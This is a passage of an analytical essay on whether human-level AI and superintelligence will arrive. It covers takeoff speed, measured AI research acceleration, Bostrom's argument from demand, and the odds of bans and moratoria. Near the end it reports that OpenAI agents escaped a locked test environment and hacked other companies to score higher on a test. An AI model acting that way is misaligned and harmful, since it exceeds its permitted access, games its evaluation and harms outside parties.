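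This defeats the proof, but Guerzhoy says plainly that he has not shown human behaviour to be learnable. One of the proposals for why it might be comes from researchers at MIT's Poggio Lab, who suggest that the world is learnable in principle because the functions that describe it are built up from simple pieces. Repairing van Rooij and colleagues' theorem would require a mathematical description of human behaviour that could be used to prove the behaviour is hard to learn, and no one has such a description.

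*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) also uses evolution to question the claim that producing beings with human-level language is intractable. A physical process on Earth did produce them, so either the usual assumptions about which problems are hard are wrong, or something exponentially unlikely happened here and we notice only because we are the result. The second explanation is Shulman and Bostrom's selection effect. It is consistent, but it requires a great deal of luck, and the repeated evolution of clever animals makes it less attractive.

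Even if the theorem were sound, it would leave some routes to human-level AI open. It concerns learning from samples of behaviour, whereas a brain scan gives information about the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The theorem is also about human-like behaviour, while human-level AI, as defined here, only has to do the work. A program that proves theorems in a way no person would, for example, still counts towards human-level ability.

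### Predictions that AI systems have overtaken by 2026

AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Anyone who took Lucas or Penrose to mean that computers would never do original mathematics was mistaken. So was anyone who concluded from Dreyfus that machines would always lack the expert's sense of which approach is promising, since finding a long proof depends on that sense. Landgrebe and Smith ask in their book why conversations with machines, such as a bank's telephone system, are still so unsatisfactory after more than fifty years. That was a reasonable question about the machines of the time, but it is a poor guide to language models, which can hold long, useful conversations on almost any subject. Elon Musk had said that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years of 2020. Their publicity in 2022 replied "not by 2025, not ever!",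 which was correct about 2025.

Van Rooij and colleagues made the most testable forecast. They wrote that performance "cannot scale up" to situations of real-world complexity, and that AI systems would go on being wrong in exponentially many situations however much they improved. In Radboud University's 2026 press release *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij repeated that companies will not "even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. The forecast has done badly as a prediction of what machines can do, because performance has continued to rise on longer and harder tasks. Whether machines have become humanlike is harder to judge. They expect impressive "decoys" that careful tests will expose, and a machine that finds a proof no human could find has not shown that it thinks like a human. But the bar in their theorem was only slightly better than guessing, and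 current models choose plausible human replies far more often than that. Anyone defending the forecast now has to say that the failures lie in situations no one has tested yet.

AI's success in mathematics does not answer the arguments that machines are limited in principle. An AI that proves a famous conjecture does so within some system of axioms, and that system still has a Gödel sentence. There are also limits on finding proofs. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes a 1974 result of Fischer and Rabin on the elementary theory of the real numbers. A mechanical method can settle every statement in that theory, but the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the statement's length. If a widely believed conjecture is true, there are also infinitely many theorems of propositional logic whose shortest proofs are too long for anyone to write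 out. No future AI will escape these limits if it runs on anything like today's computers. Human mathematicians have not escaped them either, so the limits are no reason to think that machines must stop below the human level.

The new proofs raise a and b by removing some of the reasons for keeping them low, but they do not show that human-level AI is possible. Mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work, and it has the unusual advantage that a computer can check the answers. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a machine with human-level language, the demonstration will come before a formal proof that such a machine is possible.

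## From human-level AI to superintelligence

For human-level AI to lead to a singularity, machines must go quickly from equalling people to far surpassing them. The technological completion conjecture can't show that this will happen quickly, because it has no deadline. Researchers call the pace of this transition takeoff speed. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that differing views on takeoff speed now explain much of the disagreement about the dangers of AI. Many people who aren't especially worried expect AGI very soon but think it will then take a very long time to transform the world.

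### Bostrom's reasons for expecting a short step

In 1998 Bostrom predicted that superintelligence would become technologically feasible soon after human-level AI. His simplest reason is that faster hardware would speed up the machines even if their software never improved and they learned nothing new. If processor speed doubles every 18 months, a mind that starts at human speed would think twice as fast after 18 months and, after about 6.7 doublings, roughly 100 times as fast after ten years. It would then get through a year's thinking in less than four days. Bostrom calls an intellect with roughly human abilities but far more speed a "weak superintelligence".

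A human-level machine that has only been made faster doesn't clearly meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires an intellect much smarter than the best human minds. A machine that works like an average accountant, but a hundred times as fast, finishes a century of accounts in a year, but it may never find a proof that a great mathematician would find. Bostrom seems to accept this. In his 2005 postscript, he calls a fast brain emulation only weakly superintelligent and says people might then make it strongly superintelligent by improving its architecture. Speed also shortens only the thinking, so a drug trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. And the calculation depends on the hardware trend continuing, although Bostrom trusted it for only about fifteen years ahead.

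Machines could also share skills in a way that people can't. Every surgeon has to train for years, however many good surgeons there already are. Once one machine had mastered a field, its owners could load its program or its trained connections into others, which would immediately perform just as well. Copying wouldn't make the best machine any better. To do that, developers would have to combine the strengths of several machines in one, and Bostrom thought that would depend on how standardised their parts were.

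Bostrom expected funding to rise as well, because improvements would become much more valuable once AI reached human level. The increase will be smaller if investors see human-level AI coming and spend the money beforehand.

His remaining reason matters most for a singularity. Like Good, he expected AIs to help build better AIs. He called this a positive feedback loop, but his paper doesn't estimate its strength.

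### When self-improvement accelerates

This kind of feedback loop can speed up or fade. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the AI's research ability grows faster than the problems get harder.

Suppose that AI does all the research, the amount of hardware stays fixed, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research done per month. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three quarters as long (1.5/2). If each needs three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long (3/2).

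| Doubling | Each needs 1.5 times the work | Each needs 3 times the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| 4 | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |
| 5 | 3.8 months | 60.8 months |
| Total for ten doublings | under 4 years | about 113 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the accelerating case, any number of doublings would take less than 48 months in total, though physical limits would stop a real machine from doubling forever. In the fading case, the AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If each doubling needed exactly twice as much work as the one before, there would be one doubling a year indefinitely.

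Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the same condition with a single number:

r = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

With hardware fixed and research automated, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the table, r is about 1.7 in the accelerating case and 0.63 in the fading one.

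Estimates of r from past progress may be too high, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. AI companies have been enlarging their training runs every year, which they couldn't do nearly as fast during an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson thinks the error is small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their computing power has grown much. In his invented example, a company's new algorithms appear about 3.3 times as efficient as last year's, but only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. That is about a quarter less growth on a logarithmic scale, which is enough to change the prediction if r is close to 1. An r of 1.5 would fall to about 1.1 and still predict an explosion, while an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9 and predict a fizzle.

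The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index adds more than 15% to a company's research effort, so that five points more than double it. A rough calculation from two years of data suggested that the real gain was below this threshold.

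Even a fading loop could produce superintelligence quickly if superintelligence isn't far above human level. If reaching it took only two doublings, it would take 21 months in the table's accelerating case and 30 in the fading case. If it took ten, the two cases would reach it more than a century apart. Nobody knows how many doublings are needed, so we couldn't predict how long the step will take even if we measured r precisely.

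### Measured signs of faster AI research

AI already does a large amount of work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast.

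METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested agents working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as little time as possible. METR (2026) estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. It then looked for the budget beyond which people would achieve more than an agent for the same money. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when checked again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but no model stayed ahead of people beyond about $3,000, which corresponds to a gain of little more than 1%. The agents were good value at first but then stopped finding useful changes. Newer models may keep finding them for longer, and the test did not cover people working with AI, which is how most research at AI companies is done.

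More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. But the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check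 much of the reasoning.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks similar, so it may only be the same change in training, arriving later. Epoch AI likewise found that three of its four measures of AI ability accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR partly agrees, since it gives other causes a larger role in late 2025. The public data are too sparse to settle the dispute over what has driven progress since then.

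In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Reasoning training doesn't affect this measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026) with Tom Cunningham, analyses figures that OpenAI published for thirteen of its models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fitted to the results show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

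We would expect a sharp drop like this if AI had begun to speed up research, but it could have other causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect together. If so, the steep fall should level off once the backlog is gone, whereas a strong feedback loop would keep it going. Less than a year of data is too little to distinguish the two. The measurement is also in doubt, because OpenAI's sample of code is small and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not allow for a change in how the models divide text into units. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it might have distorted the earlier slope but can't have caused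 the drop in 2026.

Lower loss is also an uncertain guide to ability. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the gains in those years came from training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that loss leaves out this later stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The mismatch has now reversed. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss breaks its earlier trend while two indices of ability do not, and METR has tried to explain why in a later note.

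Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of speed would only turn ten years of work into five. The quantity r is meant to measure whether the acceleration compounds. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. More capable AI has clearly added a lot of useful research labour, even though computing power hasn't grown any faster. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later. He concludes that continued acceleration "could go either way", and that automated research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

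### Whether better AI research leads to general superintelligence

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose median date for transformative AI is 2038, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. He thinks much depends on whether AI progress is mostly hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help. Current models may be able to do that, he thinks, but they haven't yet shown that they can produce rare ideas like connectionism, the proposal to build intelligence from networks of simple units. Ord was impressed when AI disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but he distinguishes answering a question from inventing a theory that makes new questions possible, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. The famous problems that AI has solved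 since then don't remove this doubt, because people posed those problems.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI research is well suited to hill climbing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a critic who said that most of the difficulty is in defining a measure of progress that AI can't cheat. He proposes several measures, including the loss on unseen text, how fast a system masters a new video game, and whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. The last would test for the kind of originality that Ord finds missing. But a good test can only be used to identify a new idea once somebody has had it, and the long flat stretch in OpenAI's loss shows that an easily checked measure can miss most of the improvement.

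The same critic asked where the training data would come from. Patel replies that better data has mostly meant better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. AI researchers do this work, so an automated researcher could do it too. He relies on *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), for which Patel and Han trained small models using every combination of data and model designs from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models. They also didn't test whether artificial text could replace new human writing if the supply of it runs out.

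Another reader objected that he uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He argues that this won't stop the feedback loop, because advances in AI tend to spread beyond the task that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. If Patel is right, the loop needs only an AI that is good at AI research, so it could start before human-level AI exists, and the two steps would overlap.

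Ord argues that even if the loop works perfectly, a new superintelligence would still need experience to do senior jobs. He compares it to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but isn't ready to run Apple. A chief executive needs to know the company's culture, earn people's trust and perhaps live through a business cycle. Ord estimates that reaching senior level could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. The copying Bostrom describes would shorten this, since thousands of copies could work in different companies and pool what they learn. Ord accepts that, but the copies still couldn't experience events that hadn't happened yet.

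The definition of superintelligence determines whether the graduate's lag lengthens the step. Ord wouldn't call his graduate less intelligent for lacking experience, but Bostrom's definition includes social skills and general wisdom, so a system might not qualify until it had learned these. The lag would also vary with the work, from short in mathematics to long in politics. An AI that was still learning to run a company might already be far better than any person at designing its successor.

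### How far confidence in human-level AI carries over

Someone who is confident that human-level AI is possible should be almost as confident that superintelligence is. Nature has no example of superintelligence to match the brain's example of general intelligence, but there is little reason to think the brain is close to the limit. It has to fit inside a skull, and Bostrom estimates that its neurons send signals only about a hundred times a second. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 90% chance of ever arriving, and that superintelligence has a 95% chance of eventually following if it does, should put the chance of superintelligence at about 86%.

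The same confidence gives much less support to the view that superintelligence will come soon after human-level AI. If that person also gives only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, the chance of both is 45%. Evidence from 2026 is a reason to raise the 50% somewhat, but most of it concerns AI that helps human researchers, and a self-improvement loop that runs without them could be stronger or weaker. All these figures also assume that people who build human-level AI will choose to go further.

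## Whether people will go on developing AI

The technological completion conjecture concerns what people will become able to do if they keep developing technology. They might still stop before they can build human-level AI, or become able to build it and decide not to. Bostrom answers both doubts with an argument about motives, which he first made in 1998.

### Bostrom's argument from demand

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom answered "pretty confidently" that people would choose to develop superintelligence once they could. He argued that people only have to keep wanting the next improvement for this to happen, even if nobody wants superintelligence itself. Customers want better computers, smarter software, new drugs, entertainment, and machines to take over dull or dangerous jobs. Companies profit from each step and invest in the next. There is also a strong military motive.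 He saw no natural stopping point along the way where opponents could plausibly say "hither but not further".

He expected these motives to easily overpower any resistance to developing AI up to the human level. Beyond that level, he thought strong political opposition was conceivable, because people might see superintelligence as a threat to their supremacy or survival. Development would continue if policymakers could be sure that the machines were harmless, and he thought it might well continue even if they couldn't. Some people might not mind machines gradually replacing humans, and profit, curiosity and ideology might be too strong for people to agree on a ban and enforce it. He was more confident in the paper's conclusion, where he predicted that superintelligent machines "will probably be created nevertheless".

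The part about profitable steps has held up well. Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026 in a record-breaking debut, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), AI companies now have to balance safety against pressure from investors to release new models. The part about stopping points is weaker. It shows that any line people draw will be somewhat arbitrary, but such a line can still work. Countries set speed limits, for example, even though nothing in nature separates 50 kilometres an hour from 51.

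Competition can keep AI development going even if everyone involved would rather slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard example in game theory. Suppose each of two companies gains by racing, whatever the other does. Both then race, even if both would prefer to slow down together. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026).

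If AI companies are in this position, their continued work doesn't show that they want superintelligence, and an agreement might get them out of the position if each company could check that the others were complying. Bostrom's prediction therefore depends less on how strong the motives are than on his doubt that people can reach and enforce such an agreement.

### What could end development

In 2014 Bostrom made an exception for catastrophes. He had already collected estimates of the danger in *The Future of Humanity*. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom himself thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, with no time limit, below 25%. He warned that people who write books on extinction may be the ones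 who worry about it most, which would bias the estimates upward. The estimates are also too high for the present purpose because they include disasters that superintelligence itself might cause, which would come too late to prevent its development.

A collapse of civilisation that left survivors would probably only delay AI. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but could never rebuild from. Civilisation might rise and fall repeatedly, but the cycles will eventually end in extinction or lasting growth if each one has some chance of being the last and that chance doesn't shrink towards zero too quickly.

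Governments could deliberately stop AI development by banning it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want governments to forbid it worldwide, monitor large collections of AI chips and, as a last resort, use force against anyone who breaks the rules.

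In a 2009 paper, Bostrom lists what it would take for humanity to give up technological development for good. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue. Their decision would have to bind every country and every underground group, and to hold for tens of thousands of years. The means of enforcing it, such as mind control or intensive global surveillance, would have to change human life less radically than the forbidden technology would have. A ban on advanced AI alone would be less demanding, because all other research could continue. It could also make use of a bottleneck Ord mentioned in his interview with Wiblin: only a handful of companies produce the crucial equipment for making advanced chips.

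Permanence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. If a ban has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it has a 37% chance of surviving a century and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. Such a ban only postpones AI, unless something else ends development first. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would also make the ban harder to enforce, because violating it would take less and less equipment.

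Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence over a pause. A pause ends by default, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call for such a prohibition, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire by provoking a backlash, or by letting computing power accumulate while many developers wait just below the forbidden level, ready to race when it ends. But people might also get used to the moratorium, and investors might stop betting on superintelligence, which would make the moratorium easier to maintain over time.

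That second possibility greatly changes the odds. Suppose the chance of lapsing is 5% in the first year and shrinks by a tenth every year afterwards. The moratorium then has about a 60% chance of never lapsing, even though its first-year risk is five times that of the ban in the previous example. Whether a moratorium would prevent AI or only delay it depends on whether it gains acceptance faster than technology makes it harder to enforce.

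Under any such agreement, each side needs a way to check that the other is complying. Ord suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched cuts in computing power. He thinks many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day on the problem. During the Cold War, he recalls, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Chips and data centres are also physical objects that inspectors can count, but algorithms aren't, so a treaty would probably have to limit the hardware, and the algorithms would still spread.

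### Human cloning and the choice not to build

People might also come to think that building superintelligence is wrong. Ord's example is the genetic engineering of human beings. Between about 1880 and 1920, he says, intellectuals of every kind discussed eugenics and generally assumed that people would alter the make-up of future generations as soon as they knew how. People have since gained much of that ability, but nobody seems to be cloning humans, and genetic engineering to produce superior children is not common. Ord attributes this to a change in what people wanted rather than to inspectors in every laboratory: "We stopped wanting to do it." He adds that an economist who looked only at self-interest would not have predicted that men in England would share the vote with women.

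The technological completion conjecture is about obtaining a capability, not using it, so cloning doesn't refute it. But the example shows that the conjecture alone can't establish that human-level AI will ever exist, and that Bostrom also needs his argument from demand.

The distinction between being able to do something and choosing to do it is clear for human cloning, because biologists have cloned many other mammals and know roughly what they would have to do. It is less clear for AI, because building a human-level machine may be the only convincing proof that people can. Still, people could own the chips and know the methods but decide against the final training run.

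The demand for cloning is also much weaker. Few people would gain much from a cloned child, whereas companies can sell almost every improvement in AI. And the norm can survive an occasional violation. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, scientists condemned him, a court later jailed him, and the practice did not spread. A single superintelligence might affect everyone on Earth, so a norm against building one would have to be almost perfectly effective. Such a norm would be easier to enforce in one respect, because training a leading AI system still takes a huge data centre, which is harder to hide than a fertility clinic. In 2026 Bostrom said it would be catastrophic if superintelligence were permanently prevented, but he called that outcome far-fetched.

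### Why a later date makes arrival less likely

Catastrophes, bans and changes in norms can prevent human-level AI only if they come before it does. The longer it takes to arrive, the more likely it is that one of them comes first. Let h be the chance that human-level AI arrives in any given year, and let c be the chance that AI development ends permanently in that year. (In the first section, c stood for the overall chance that development does not stop.) Suppose both chances stay constant from year to year until one of the two events happens.

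AI then arrives in the first year with probability h. For it to arrive in the second year, neither event can have happened in the first, so the probability is (1 − h − c) × h. Each further year multiplies this by another (1 − h − c), and the sum over all years is

p = h + (1 − h − c)h + (1 − h − c)²h + … = h / (h + c)

The table applies the formula to three values of c. Leslie's estimate of extinction, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.07% a year, and Rees's is about 0.7%. The middle value, 0.2%, amounts to about 18% over a century.

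| Yearly chance of arrival (h) | Average wait if nothing stops development | p if c is 0.07% | p if c is 0.2% | p if c is 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| 1% | 100 years | 93% | 83% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 59% | 33% | 13% |

The longer human-level AI takes to arrive, the more time there is for something to prevent it, just as Bostrom's traveller is more likely to meet with an accident on a journey of five weeks than on one of five hours. Someone who expects it within a decade or so can be confident that it will come, but someone who expects to wait a thousand years should be much less sure, even if they are certain that it is possible. The claim that human-level AI will very likely come regardless of the date is therefore not strictly right. Bostrom's conditional claim avoids this problem because it assumes that development continues, but anyone who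 drops that condition also needs a view on the date.

The formula also implies that a temporary ban would both postpone AI and slightly reduce the chance that it is ever developed. If h is 10% and c is 0.2%, a twenty-year ban lowers p from 98% to 94%, because something else might end development for good during those twenty years.

But neither chance is likely to stay constant. Bostrom suggests that the next few centuries may be a critical period, after which humanity will have survived its most dangerous inventions and perhaps settled other planets. If h were 0.1%, and c were 0.2% for three hundred years and then fell to zero, p would be about 60%, compared with 33% if c stayed constant. The two chances may also affect each other. Ord expects that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible, and that the United States and China could then agree not to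 build superintelligence. In that case, c would rise as h did, and being close to human-level AI would be less reassuring to someone who wants it than the top row suggests.

### The charge that companies manufacture inevitability

Some critics think that forecasts like Bostrom's help to cause what they predict. O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine. He argues that investors fund AI companies because AGI seems near, researchers join them because they think the future lies there, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their national champions. Other kinds of AI lose money and talent, until the future "narrows to match the prediction". O'Sullivan thinks the usual forecast of five to twenty years suits the companies because it is near enough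 to justify enormous investment now and distant enough to defer accountability. He credits *Superintelligence* with turning incoherent fears into a rigorous framework, but complains that Bostrom's careful classifications made even wild speculation look scientific.

Much of this is compatible with what Bostrom wrote in 1998. Both men think that profit and rivalry drive development. Bostrom treats these motives as evidence of what people will do, while O'Sullivan stresses that people could choose differently. A self-fulfilling prophecy still comes true, so O'Sullivan's mechanism is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner. A forecast that companies profit from deserves careful checking, but their profit doesn't make it false. Bostrom also made his forecast long before there was an AGI industry to benefit from it, and he never said that superintelligence would come whatever people did.

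The criticism does more damage to the claim that a ban would fail. People who are convinced that nobody can stop AI have no reason to try, so believing that c is small helps to keep it small. Their resignation then looks like evidence that they were right. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) also denies that superintelligence is inevitable and asks why people find the idea so easy to believe. The writer Samuel Butler observed as early as 1863 that machines were improving faster than people, and AI has gone within five years from barely forming a sentence to committing cybercrime on its own. But such a trend shows only what happens while people keep working on AI.

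Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, but adds that regulation helps determine where that is. This bears on the argument from demand because the profitability of Bostrom's steps depends on the law. A government that made developers pay for the harm their systems cause could make some of those steps unattractive.

O'Sullivan is less convincing when he treats the danger as imaginary and attention to it as a distraction from surveillance, bias and bad working conditions. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. The pause was temporary, but OpenAI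 did not wait for its rivals to stop first.

### Slowing and stopping in the proposals of 2026

Most of the prominent proposals of 2026 ask developers to slow down or prepare to, and would not stop the development of human-level AI. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the American government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter doesn't ask anyone to use those tools yet. Its reasons for creating them are that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

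This wording attracted people with quite different aims. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects comments from the signatories. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Soares thought the letter far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

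In September, the lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety went further and called on AI companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework at once (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the companies to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for more capable systems. A slowdown on these terms might never end if safety progress never overtook that race.

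Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposal from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, shared limits on how fast companies in democratic countries advance, and an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when studying AI systems to learn about the dangers of advanced AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can act, deceive and hack, so he believes researchers could use an extra year or two to make advanced AI much safer.

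In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance.

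Anthropic's first steps are small. It has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times points out that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 15%, while a 90-day wait could double it. Both effects would be smaller in practice, since people and older models would keep working during the wait.

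Delays this short barely change the chance that human-level AI ever arrives. With c at 0.2% a year, a six-week delay lowers p by about 0.02 percentage points. Even a slowdown that cut h from 10% to 5% would lower p only from 98% to 96%. If the extra caution also halved c, by making a permanent disaster less likely, p wouldn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of h to c.

The tools for slowing down AI development could matter more than the delays. According to Quartz, Anthropic's view in June was that a credible slowdown would require leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Governments that could verify a slowdown could use many of the same tools to enforce a ban. Amodei's claim that stopping is infeasible would then be harder to defend, and the argument would be about whether stopping is desirable.

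## Dates derived from brain hardware and from expert surveys

Bostrom's reasons for expecting human-level AI don't imply a date, so any estimate has to come from another method. Two of the older methods are comparing computers with the human brain and asking experts. Bostrom tried the first in 1998 and the second in 2012 and 2013, in a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller.

### The hardware estimate of 1998

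Bostrom began by estimating how much computing the brain does. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains perhaps 5 bits of information. The product is

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom put the brain's processing power at 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher. But he thought it might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the brain's background noise, and a computer might not need to copy all that repetition.

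His lower figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges, and robot builders know roughly how much computing power a program needs to do the same. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina and so needs about 100,000 times the power, or 10¹⁴ operations per second. He checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured the fraction. If it were one three-hundredth, the same match would imply a brain ten times as powerful.

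The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. The number of doublings needed to match the brain is therefore

n = log₂(power required / 1.5 × 10¹²)

Computing power would have to double 6.1 times to reach Moravec's figure and 16 times to reach Bostrom's. Bostrom considered two versions of Moore's law, the trend of exponential growth in computing power, one with a doubling every 12 months and the other with a doubling every 18.

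| Power required (operations per second) | Doublings from 1997 | Year if power doubles every 12 months | Year if power doubles every 18 months | Bostrom's own years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's later dates fit the unrounded product in the last row, so he probably used that and rounded only when writing the figure down. The one-year discrepancy in the first row is too small to matter.

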